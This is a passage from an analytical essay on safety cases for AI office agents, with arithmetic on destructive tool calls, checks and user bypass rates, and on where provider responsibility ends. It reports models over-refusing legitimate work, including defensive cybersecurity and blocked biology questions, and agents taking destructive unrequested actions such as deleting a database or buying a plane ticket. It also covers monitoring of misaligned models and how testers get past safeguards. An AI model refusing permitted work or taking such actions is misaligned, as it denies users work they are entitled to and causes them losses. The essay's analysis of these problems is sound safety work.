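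A developer can argue that a system is incapable of serious harm, that controls would prevent the harm, that the system reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. The argument from incapability is the best established, but it doesn't work for an office agent, because an agent that can organise files can also delete them. The provider has to rely on the agent's behaviour and on controls, and measure both.

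Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes fairly close to this form. Its section on *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A month later, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objected that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The numbering helps readers find the step they doubt, but her objection still applies to claims that use words like "low" and "somewhat likely", because it is unclear what result would prove them wrong. Testable claims should be easier to make about careless use than about loss of control, because careless use happens every day and a provider can count much of it.

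### An example case about attackers

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other organisations have worked through a complete example for deliberate misuse. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its developer must show that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a fixed threshold. The developer links its test results to that threshold in five steps:

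1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would ask.
2. Paid testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much time they need for each additional answer.
3. Other testers measure how much time account bans would add.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt this kind of harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
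5. The developer calculates the expected annual harm with the assistant and subtracts the harm expected without it.

The calculation in the last step uses this formula for each situation:

expected annual harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards reduce the harm by making each step take longer. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and with an unprotected assistant they would reach a given chance of success after 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, they need 80 days to reach the same chance. If 50% of them would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80 days, the number who reach that chance falls from 50 to 5.

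After release, testers keep looking for weaknesses, including any that other people have found and shared, and the developer updates the risk estimate with the results. If the developer then expects the risk to pass the threshold, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To see whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated all the safeguards failing suddenly. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because misuse attempts of this kind take a long time.

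The researchers describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the one-month limit as arbitrary. Experts have to guess how many people would attempt a rare crime and how patient they would be. The example is valuable because each test changes an estimate, and the developer has agreed in advance what to do when the estimate gets too high.

### Adapting the example to careless users

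Three features of the example would mislead a provider that applied it unchanged to careless use. First, the testers are more skilled than the people they stand in for. This makes the estimate cautious for amateur attackers, who will probably do worse than the testers, but too optimistic for tired office workers, who will notice fewer dangerous requests than a skilled and attentive tester. A provider studying carelessness therefore needs to test ordinary users during their normal work.

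The example also assumes that delay discourages people. Someone who gives an agent too much access isn't trying to cause harm, so they have no harmful plan that delay could make them give up. Extra steps may even push them to choose the setting that removes all the steps. The provider should therefore measure what share of dangerous actions go ahead, instead of how long it takes to defeat a safeguard.

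Speed is the largest difference. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so having a month to respond would not have helped. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving harms as an open question. An agent's provider needs controls that work before each action and a way to change settings for everyone within hours.

### What companies count as misuse

AI companies usually mean deliberate harm when they write about misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the word for cases where a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm. It separately classes harm that a system causes without realising it as "mistakes", as when an agent burns out a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves mistakes to standard safety engineering, such as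 testing and redundancy.

This is a sensible way to divide research, since backups and tests prevent many accidents. But the operator who let the agent run the power grid unsupervised fits neither category well. The standard practice for such cases is human factors engineering, which the FDA expects of medical device makers, but most AI companies have no regulator that expects it of them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, has had a similar emphasis. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy had so far come into force mainly to address "high-stakes human misuse". The August 2026 report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Careless customers could contribute to the first of these risks by giving a misaligned model broad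 access. The report claims that customers' use is less likely than use inside Anthropic to lead to a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it examines.

OpenAI now routinely tests for one foreseeable kind of use, by people in emotional distress. OpenAI and Anthropic both study how people supervise their coding agents. This research is useful evidence for a safety case, but a company can publish it without saying what result would stop a release.

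The threshold for "catastrophic" explains much of the gap. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. If careless use of an agent cost its customers $300 million a year, the damage would fall far short of that threshold. They limit their paper to catastrophic risks but note that safety cases could address others.

Some outside proposals are broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine intentional misuse, errors that harm users or their property, and social effects such as addiction to AI. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI) advises developers of specialised models to test, at minimum, "intended vs foreseeable unintended use cases" before release. That phrase is close to the ISO definition, and there is no obvious reason to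 apply it to a specialised model such as a music generator but not to an agent that can delete files.

### How outside reviewers tested Anthropic's claims

A developer's safety case needs readers who have no stake in the release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for the evaluator METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training.

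The reason a system is safe matters because it determines when that conclusion will stop being true. If a model is safe because it is not capable of serious damage, the next model may not be. Similarly, the provider of an office agent may find few lost files because its check works well, or because customers have so far given the agent only small jobs. In the second situation, the safety case will fail once customers trust the agent with larger jobs.

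Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer of an office agent could likewise ask the provider for the worst incidents it withheld and for proof that its monitoring can find a loss that no customer has reported.

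This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) had been more critical in an earlier case, finding in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

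### A hypothetical release

Suppose a provider wants to release an office agent that makes 50 million *tool calls* a day, each of them a single action such as opening a file or running a command. Once in every 100,000 calls, it proposes something destructive that the user does not want. The number of these actions that go ahead is:

calls × rate of destructive proposals × share not caught

The first two numbers give 500 destructive proposals a day. If users review every call and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as people did in Anthropic's experiment, 432 go ahead. If an automatic check catches 89%, as Anthropic's did in the same experiment, 55 go ahead.

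These results depend on inputs that could easily be wrong. The next table starts from the automatic check and changes one input at a time:

| Change | Destructive actions a day |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Use doubles to 100 million calls a day | 110 |
| Customers assign riskier work, and the agent proposes a destructive action once in 20,000 calls | 275 |
| The check catches 83%, as it did in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases | 85 |
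| A quarter of calls bypass the check, and nobody reviews them | 166 |
| All four changes together | 1,888 |

A fall in the catch rate from 89% to 83% raises the number of destructive actions by more than half. The bypass figure is also realistic, at least for programmers, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In that row, 125 of the 166 actions come from calls that bypass the check. Even a perfect check would leave those 125, so the provider would gain more by getting people to keep the check on than by improving it.

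### The claim this evidence could support

The provider should not claim that 55 destructive actions a day will go ahead, because the true number could be much higher. It could use more cautious inputs and make a claim like this:

> On office accounts making up to 50 million tool calls a day, this version of the agent will average fewer than 150 unwanted destructive actions a day over any week. This claim lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the provider changes the model, its tools or its default settings.

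Three smaller claims would support it:

- The agent proposes a destructive action no more than once in 100,000 calls.
- The check runs on at least 95% of calls.
- The check catches at least 80% of the destructive actions it sees.

If all three claims are only just true, 95 destructive actions a day get past the check and another 25 never reach it. The total of 120 leaves a margin of 30. The catch rate in the third claim is well below the 89% from Anthropic's experiment because planted commands may be easier to recognise than real mistakes. Even so, with only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%, which would make the claim false.

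The assumption most likely to fail is that the check runs on nearly every call. If it ran on fewer than 87.5% of calls, the total could exceed 150 even if the other two claims held. Users have a reason to turn the check off whenever it blocks something they want, and the provider may turn it off by accident. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, or automated filters. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, which presumably get much closer attention than lost office files.

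### From the claim to a decision

The claim does not settle whether 150 destructive actions a day is acceptable. If one in ten destroyed something with no backup, there would be 15 permanent losses a day. If the agent had two million users, about one user in 365 would suffer such a loss each year. This might be tolerable for draft documents but not for payroll records.

The provider should set its risk limit before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to set the limit just above them. Buhl and colleagues describe two common approaches. A comparative claim would require the agent to destroy no more than the same staff would by accident if they did the work themselves. Some makers of self-driving cars define safety this way. The second approach, used in other industries, sets an upper limit on risk and a lower level that needs no further action, and requires every reasonable precaution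 in between. A provider whose risk fell between the two would still have to add a recovery folder if it were easy to build.

| Decision | When it makes sense | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The claim holds with a margin, and the remaining harm is acceptable | Release to offices whose files have backups |
| Limit by user or feature | A few users or features account for most of the serious harm | Stop the agent from deleting backups or live databases |
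| Change the default | Most people keep whatever setting they start with | Turn the check on for everyone, and allow bypassing only on isolated machines |
| Delay | Important evidence is missing, and the provider can get it soon | Hold back email access until the provider has tested it |
| Withdraw | Harm passes the limit, and no faster remedy works | Turn off file deletion until the check works again |

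Delaying a release can also cause harm if people are already using something worse. If customers now rely on permission prompts, 432 destructive actions go ahead each day. Releasing the available check would cut that to 55, so waiting 30 days for a better one would allow about 11,300 more destructive actions. But if the agent is new and customers would otherwise do the work by hand, they lose only the agent's benefits while they wait, and the provider can be more patient.

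Limiting a feature is often better than a full release or a delay, because serious losses are probably not spread evenly across actions. If 5 of the 55 daily actions hit live databases, blocking those 5 would reduce the count by only 9% but might prevent most of the damage. Some customers need an agent that can work on live systems. The provider could offer them one separately, with its own safety case and a person approving each of the rare actions that hit live databases.

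A provider can withdraw a model only while it controls the model. Partnership on AI points out that after a developer releases a model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy), the developer cannot shut down the systems other people build with them. A safety case for such a model therefore cannot rely on withdrawal.

### When to reopen the case

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software or users' behaviour changes. They recommend stating the conditions under which a finding is valid and dropping it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the office agent, the triggers could be:

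| What the provider measures | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | The weekly average passes 50 million a day |
| Destructive proposals | The weekly rate passes one in 100,000 calls |
| Share of calls checked | It falls below 95% overall, or in any large group of users |
| Planted dangerous actions | The check catches fewer than 825 of 1,000 in a week |
| Permanent losses | Customers report more than 15 a day, or any loss of a kind the case left out |
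| Changes to the product | The provider adds a new model, tool, default setting or type of customer |

The planted actions are harmless fakes, and the limit of 825 allows for random variation. A check that still caught 89% of them would almost never fail this weekly test, and one that had fallen to 80% would pass about 3% of the time.

The provider should measure the share of calls checked in each group as well as overall. If accountants make 4% of calls and all the accountants turn off the check, 96% of calls could still be checked overall, but the people handling a company's financial records would have no protection.

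Missed actions are much harder to count directly. At 120 a day among 50 million calls, they make up about one call in 417,000, so a random sample of 100,000 calls would usually contain none. The provider would have to look for signs of losses, such as requests to restore files and instructions to undo what the agent has just done.

A trigger should also be clear enough that two careful readers would agree on whether the company has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers are less likely to disagree about a count of planted actions than about how far AI has sped up research.

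The response also has to be fast. If the check failed completely, all 500 destructive proposals would go ahead each day, or 15,000 over the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for attackers. If software noticed the failure and paused the agent within an hour, about 21 would go ahead. The provider should rehearse this response before release, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for their own case.

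Companies also have to act on the triggers they set, and there may be nobody who can make them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's scaling policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is easier to justify for catastrophic risks, where the science is new and a rigid rule may turn out to be wrong. It is a weaker excuse for ignoring a rise in deleted files, because pausing one feature disrupts a company much less than halting its research.

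### The problem of confirmation bias

People who must argue that a product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Critics have long objected that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and report little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They also report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but practitioners are not neutral judges of their own method.

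The office agent shows how the bias could operate. A team under pressure to release would choose the 89% catch rate over the 83%, assume that few people turn off the check, and describe lost files as recoverable. Each choice would be defensible, but together they could make a product that destroys hundreds of files a day appear to destroy a few dozen. The neat arithmetic would also make the estimate seem more certain than it was.

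If the team abandoned safety cases, it would still make these assumptions, but nobody else could see them. A better remedy is to have different people write, review and try to break the case, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. Clymer and colleagues pay their testers large sums for defeating safeguards and give them no other stake, such as shares in the company. A provider could do the same for careless use by rewarding a separate team for each assumption it disproves, for example by finding an office where most staff have turned off the check.

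Reviewers need independence, access and the right incentives. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access, and stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. For an office agent, comparable access would include the raw records of deleted files, so reviewers could calculate the catch rate themselves.

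## Where does a provider's responsibility for its users' conduct end?

A provider's responsibility ends roughly where somebody else can prevent the harm more easily and knows enough to do so. By that test, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has considerable responsibility to protect careless users, while a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can do little to protect them after release. Some critics would draw the line earlier, arguing that a model cannot predict how people will use its output, that restrictions burden careful people, that protection makes users careless, and that any accident looks foreseeable once it has happened.

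### What a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that harm usually depends on facts outside the model. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary marketing emails too. A model also can't determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

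They are right about much deliberate misuse, but their argument moves the duty elsewhere without removing it. They want most defences outside the model, such as email scanners. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for and report misuse, and they think developers should morally bear some of the costs that harmful uses impose on society. Their argument excludes overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, such as a patient following a chatbot's bad dosing schedule, and they accept that studying the model makes sense in those cases.

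Careless users also seldom hide the context, unlike attackers, who show the model only the harmless part of the job. An employee who wants some files tidied has no reason to conceal that one folder has no backup, and the software around the model can often detect this. The model's lack of that information is then a reason to build the check into the product.

Safety engineers outside AI already assess a system in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. An example is assessing a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Work on the most capable AI models is mostly "upstream", meaning that it looks at dangers that do not depend on any one application.

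In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. That fits careless use better than a blanket rule. Sycophancy comes largely from training, so the model's developer is best placed to reduce it. Whoever builds or configures the product decides whether an agent can reach the backups.

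### What restrictions cost everyone else

People who understand a risk may reasonably choose to take it, and a restriction meant for others takes that choice away. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, and refused even when helping raised no separate safety concern. They often acknowledged what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help.

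Refusals can also hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to break into. Requests in which students said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than those without such a statement (11.6%). When the researchers deleted the claim of permission from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

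There is some reason for a model to ignore such a claim, since attackers make it too, but counting it against the user penalizes honest users. The models date from 2024 and the count includes vague answers as well as flat refusals, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

A more recent case shows how a restriction can affect some users much more than others. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In the company's own apps, a less capable model answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this fallback on only about 8% of its tasks, but most of those tasks were science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.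 When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block, and in its own tests the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) argues that researchers in blocked fields have no adequate substitute. Anthropic now offers verified life scientists looser safeguards on some models, which helps those who can get verified. The company defends the original block by saying it would otherwise have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That defence is reasonable when the danger is a biological weapon, but it would be a bad one for a block meant to stop people from misreading their blood tests.

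How users react to a refusal is harder to measure, because people who make risky requests differ from those who don't. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this by using the randomness in models' replies. A model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one, so he could compare what the two users did next. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and data that he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. He found no clear effect in the other six.

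For one model, the adjustment reduced the gap between refused and answered users from 21 points to 3. Kireyev warns against applying these figures to consumer products, because the data came from platforms popular with enthusiasts and testers. A user leaving a conversation is also not clearly a bad outcome, since the company loses some engagement but the user may have gone to a doctor.

A user whom an AI refuses to help may have nobody else to turn to. Child-safety specialists interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) judged that a refusal, which safety tests usually score as the safe answer, can cause harm. One doubted that a child who did not recognise an abusive relationship would call a number labelled "national sexual assault". In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a clinician said that giving a distressed person only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up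 on them". These are expert opinions, not measured outcomes, but they weaken the assumption that refusing is always the cautious choice.

Nearly all this evidence concerns refusals, and most of the refusals were meant to stop attackers. Safeguards for careless people can often be much less intrusive. In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a test for rules of this kind, which they called *asymmetric paternalism*. Leaving out effects on company profits, a safeguard passes if:

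*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *I*

Here *p* is the share of people who would otherwise make the mistake, *B* is what each of them gains from the safeguard, *C* is what each of the others loses because of it, and *I* is the cost per person of providing it.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's users would each carelessly lose $500 of work a year. Preventing every loss would then be worth $5 per user. Confirmation screens that take each user 20 minutes a year cost about $10 in time at $30 an hour, so they aren't worth it even if they catch every mistake. A recovery folder that costs $1 per user and takes nobody any time is easily worth it. Autonomy and overblocking are therefore much stronger arguments against refusing or interrupting everyone than against making mistakes reversible.

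### Does protection make people careless?

Economists call it *moral hazard* when people take less care because somebody else will bear the loss. Safety researchers call a related effect *risk compensation*, in which people who feel safer take more risks. In the classic argument for it, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because protected drivers drove more dangerously and more pedestrians died.

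The best support for this view comes from a study of taxis in Munich in the 1980s, by the psychologists Karl Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl. The taxis were the same except that only some had antilock brakes. Over three years, the two groups had accidents at about the same rate. Observers rode along without the drivers knowing they were being observed, and found that drivers with antilock brakes took sharper turns and stayed in their lanes less well.

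Other car safety technology has done much better. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states as they introduced seat-belt laws. They reported in 2003 that the laws saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more. In 2010, Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half.

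The taxi study is detailed but covers one city and one unusual group of drivers. The other two studies use far more data, but neither was a randomised experiment. Together, the three suggest that risk compensation occurs with some devices but seldom cancels their whole benefit. If a safeguard prevents a share *r* of the harm from each risky act, and people respond by increasing their risky acts by a share *k*, the remaining harm is (1 − *r*)(1 + *k*) times the original. For example, if a safeguard halves the harm from each risky act and people take 20% more risks, 60% of the original harm remains.

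One plausible reason antilock brakes encourage riskier driving more than stability control does is that drivers can feel antilock brakes working and take advantage of them, whereas stability control rarely acts and most drivers forget about it. Nobody has shown which of the two an AI safeguard resembles, but an automatic check advertised as a way to leave an agent running for hours looks more like antilock brakes, and a backup made in the background more like stability control. Moral hazard is therefore a reason for a provider to be careful about how it promotes a safeguard, but a poor reason to omit it.

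Companies respond to incentives too. If users bore every loss from careless use, providers would have less reason to prevent it.

### Why accidents look foreseeable afterwards

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred. They rated that outcome more likely than other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Most were unaware that this knowledge had affected their estimates. Psychologists now call this effect *hindsight bias*.

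In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others acted as jurors after a flood had happened. They heard much the same evidence, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructing jurors to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

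The participants were volunteers in a simulated case, but the result gives reason to doubt judgments, made after a death, that the misuse was "reasonably foreseeable". Jurors in a suit against an AI company already know the outcome, as do journalists and regulators. A provider can fairly object that it had to consider thousands of possible accidents, not just the one now in court.

The best remedy is to write down and date predictions before release, because memory of them is unreliable. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember giving higher odds than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

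A provider needs to attach probabilities to its predictions of misuse. A list of every conceivable misuse would not help it plan, and an opposing lawyer could use the list to argue that the provider had foreseen any accident that occurred. If the provider instead gave each of 40 kinds of misuse a 10% chance of appearing in the first year, about four should appear. If 15 did, it would know it had been too optimistic.

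A provider's own list of the misuses it expects cannot settle what was foreseeable, because the provider may not have looked very hard. It could therefore also pay several outside specialists to write their own lists without seeing the provider's. If most of them predicted a misuse that later hurt someone, the provider could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. If none did, their lists would be better evidence for the provider's defence than anything it could gather after the harm.

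### Who can prevent the harm at least cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the same principle when they discuss responsibility for misuse.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to divide responsibility for agents, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have demanded a human's consent.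 Since each can blame the others, the paper proposes that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

That rule ensures that someone is responsible, but it does not determine who should pay, and the paper makes no strong recommendation about that. OpenAI also has an interest in an account that puts some of the blame on users. Still, Calabresi's test points fairly clearly to the deployer in this example, because one approval rule for large purchases would have protected all its customers, while the airline would have had to inconvenience all its passengers.

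The comparison has to count the cost to everyone who would need to take the precaution. If a million people each spend an extra minute a day checking an agent's work, that adds up to about 16,700 hours, or $500,000 a day at $30 an hour. An automatic safeguard could be expensive for the provider and still cost less than that. The user is better placed to take the precaution when it depends on something only the user knows, such as which of two similar folders holds the final draft.

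Responsibility for how the same model is used can shift with context. Shavit and colleagues suggest that more of it may fall on the user when a hospital doctor uses a diagnostic agent, and more on the app's developer when a company sells the agent to consumers. Later researchers pay more attention to the companies between model developers and users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the developers who build systems on top of models as often the final link in putting safety practices into operation. Gardhouse and colleagues found that deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, although EU law gives them few duties.

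Applied to three common situations, the test gives different answers:

| Situation | Who can see the misuse | Who can still change the product | Who should do most to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on the provider's servers | The provider, across many users | The provider | The provider |
| A company switches off an agent's safeguard | The company, and the provider if it keeps records | Both | The company, if it understood the risk |
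| A model that people download | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs or adapts it | The maker before release, then whoever builds or hosts the product |

The provider of a hosted chatbot can see patterns that no single user could, and it can change the product for everyone within hours. If people ask how to reduce a dose of medicine, the provider can have the chatbot ask what the medicine is for before it answers. Users can easily give a truthful reply. Someone who lies to get a dose-reduction schedule takes on much of the responsibility, because the provider's main remaining option would be to refuse everyone. But if thousands of people told the same lie, the provider would know that its question did not work.

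Suppose a company turns off an agent's automatic check for all its staff so that overnight jobs do not stall. The company knows which of its computers hold live data, and it could have turned the check off only on isolated machines. Its employees may not know the check is off. The company can therefore prevent harm more easily than the provider or the employees can, provided it knew what the setting did. The provider should still explain the setting plainly and let customers limit it to particular machines. The provider bears more of the responsibility if its sales staff recommended the setting, or if the check blocked so much ordinary work that customers had little choice but to turn it off.

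Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its maker cannot see how they use it, fix faults in their copies or take the model back. The maker can easily reduce the risk of harm only before release, by testing the model, training it to ask before taking destructive actions and documenting its known failures. It therefore has reason to do more of this work than the provider of a hosted model would.

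After an open model is released, the duty has to pass to others. Partnership on AI recommends distributing it among the companies that train open models, those that adapt them and other parties. François and colleagues point out that most models hosted by their providers come with some safety filters, while developers who use open models often have to find and connect their own. But these developers control all their safety tools, and unexpected updates from the model's maker can't disrupt those tools.

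For careless use, the most important of these parties is often the developer who writes the agent software. Model weights alone cannot delete a file. The developer has to connect the model to a disk or an email account, and can also add a recovery folder or limit what the agent can reach, whichever model it uses.

Makers of open models also argue that withholding a model achieves little if people can already get a similar one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. The argument is fairly strong for attackers, who will look for a substitute, but weaker for careless people, who mostly use whatever model their software contains. If a new open model deleted the wrong files twice as often as its rivals and became popular because it was cheap, it would add a lot of harm without helping attackers.

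A provider's responsibility has limits. A hobbyist might download a model's free weights, write a script that gives it access to her whole disk, ignore the documented warnings and lose her photographs. The maker could not have seen the script, no intermediary company was involved, and she could have copied the photographs to another drive in a few minutes.
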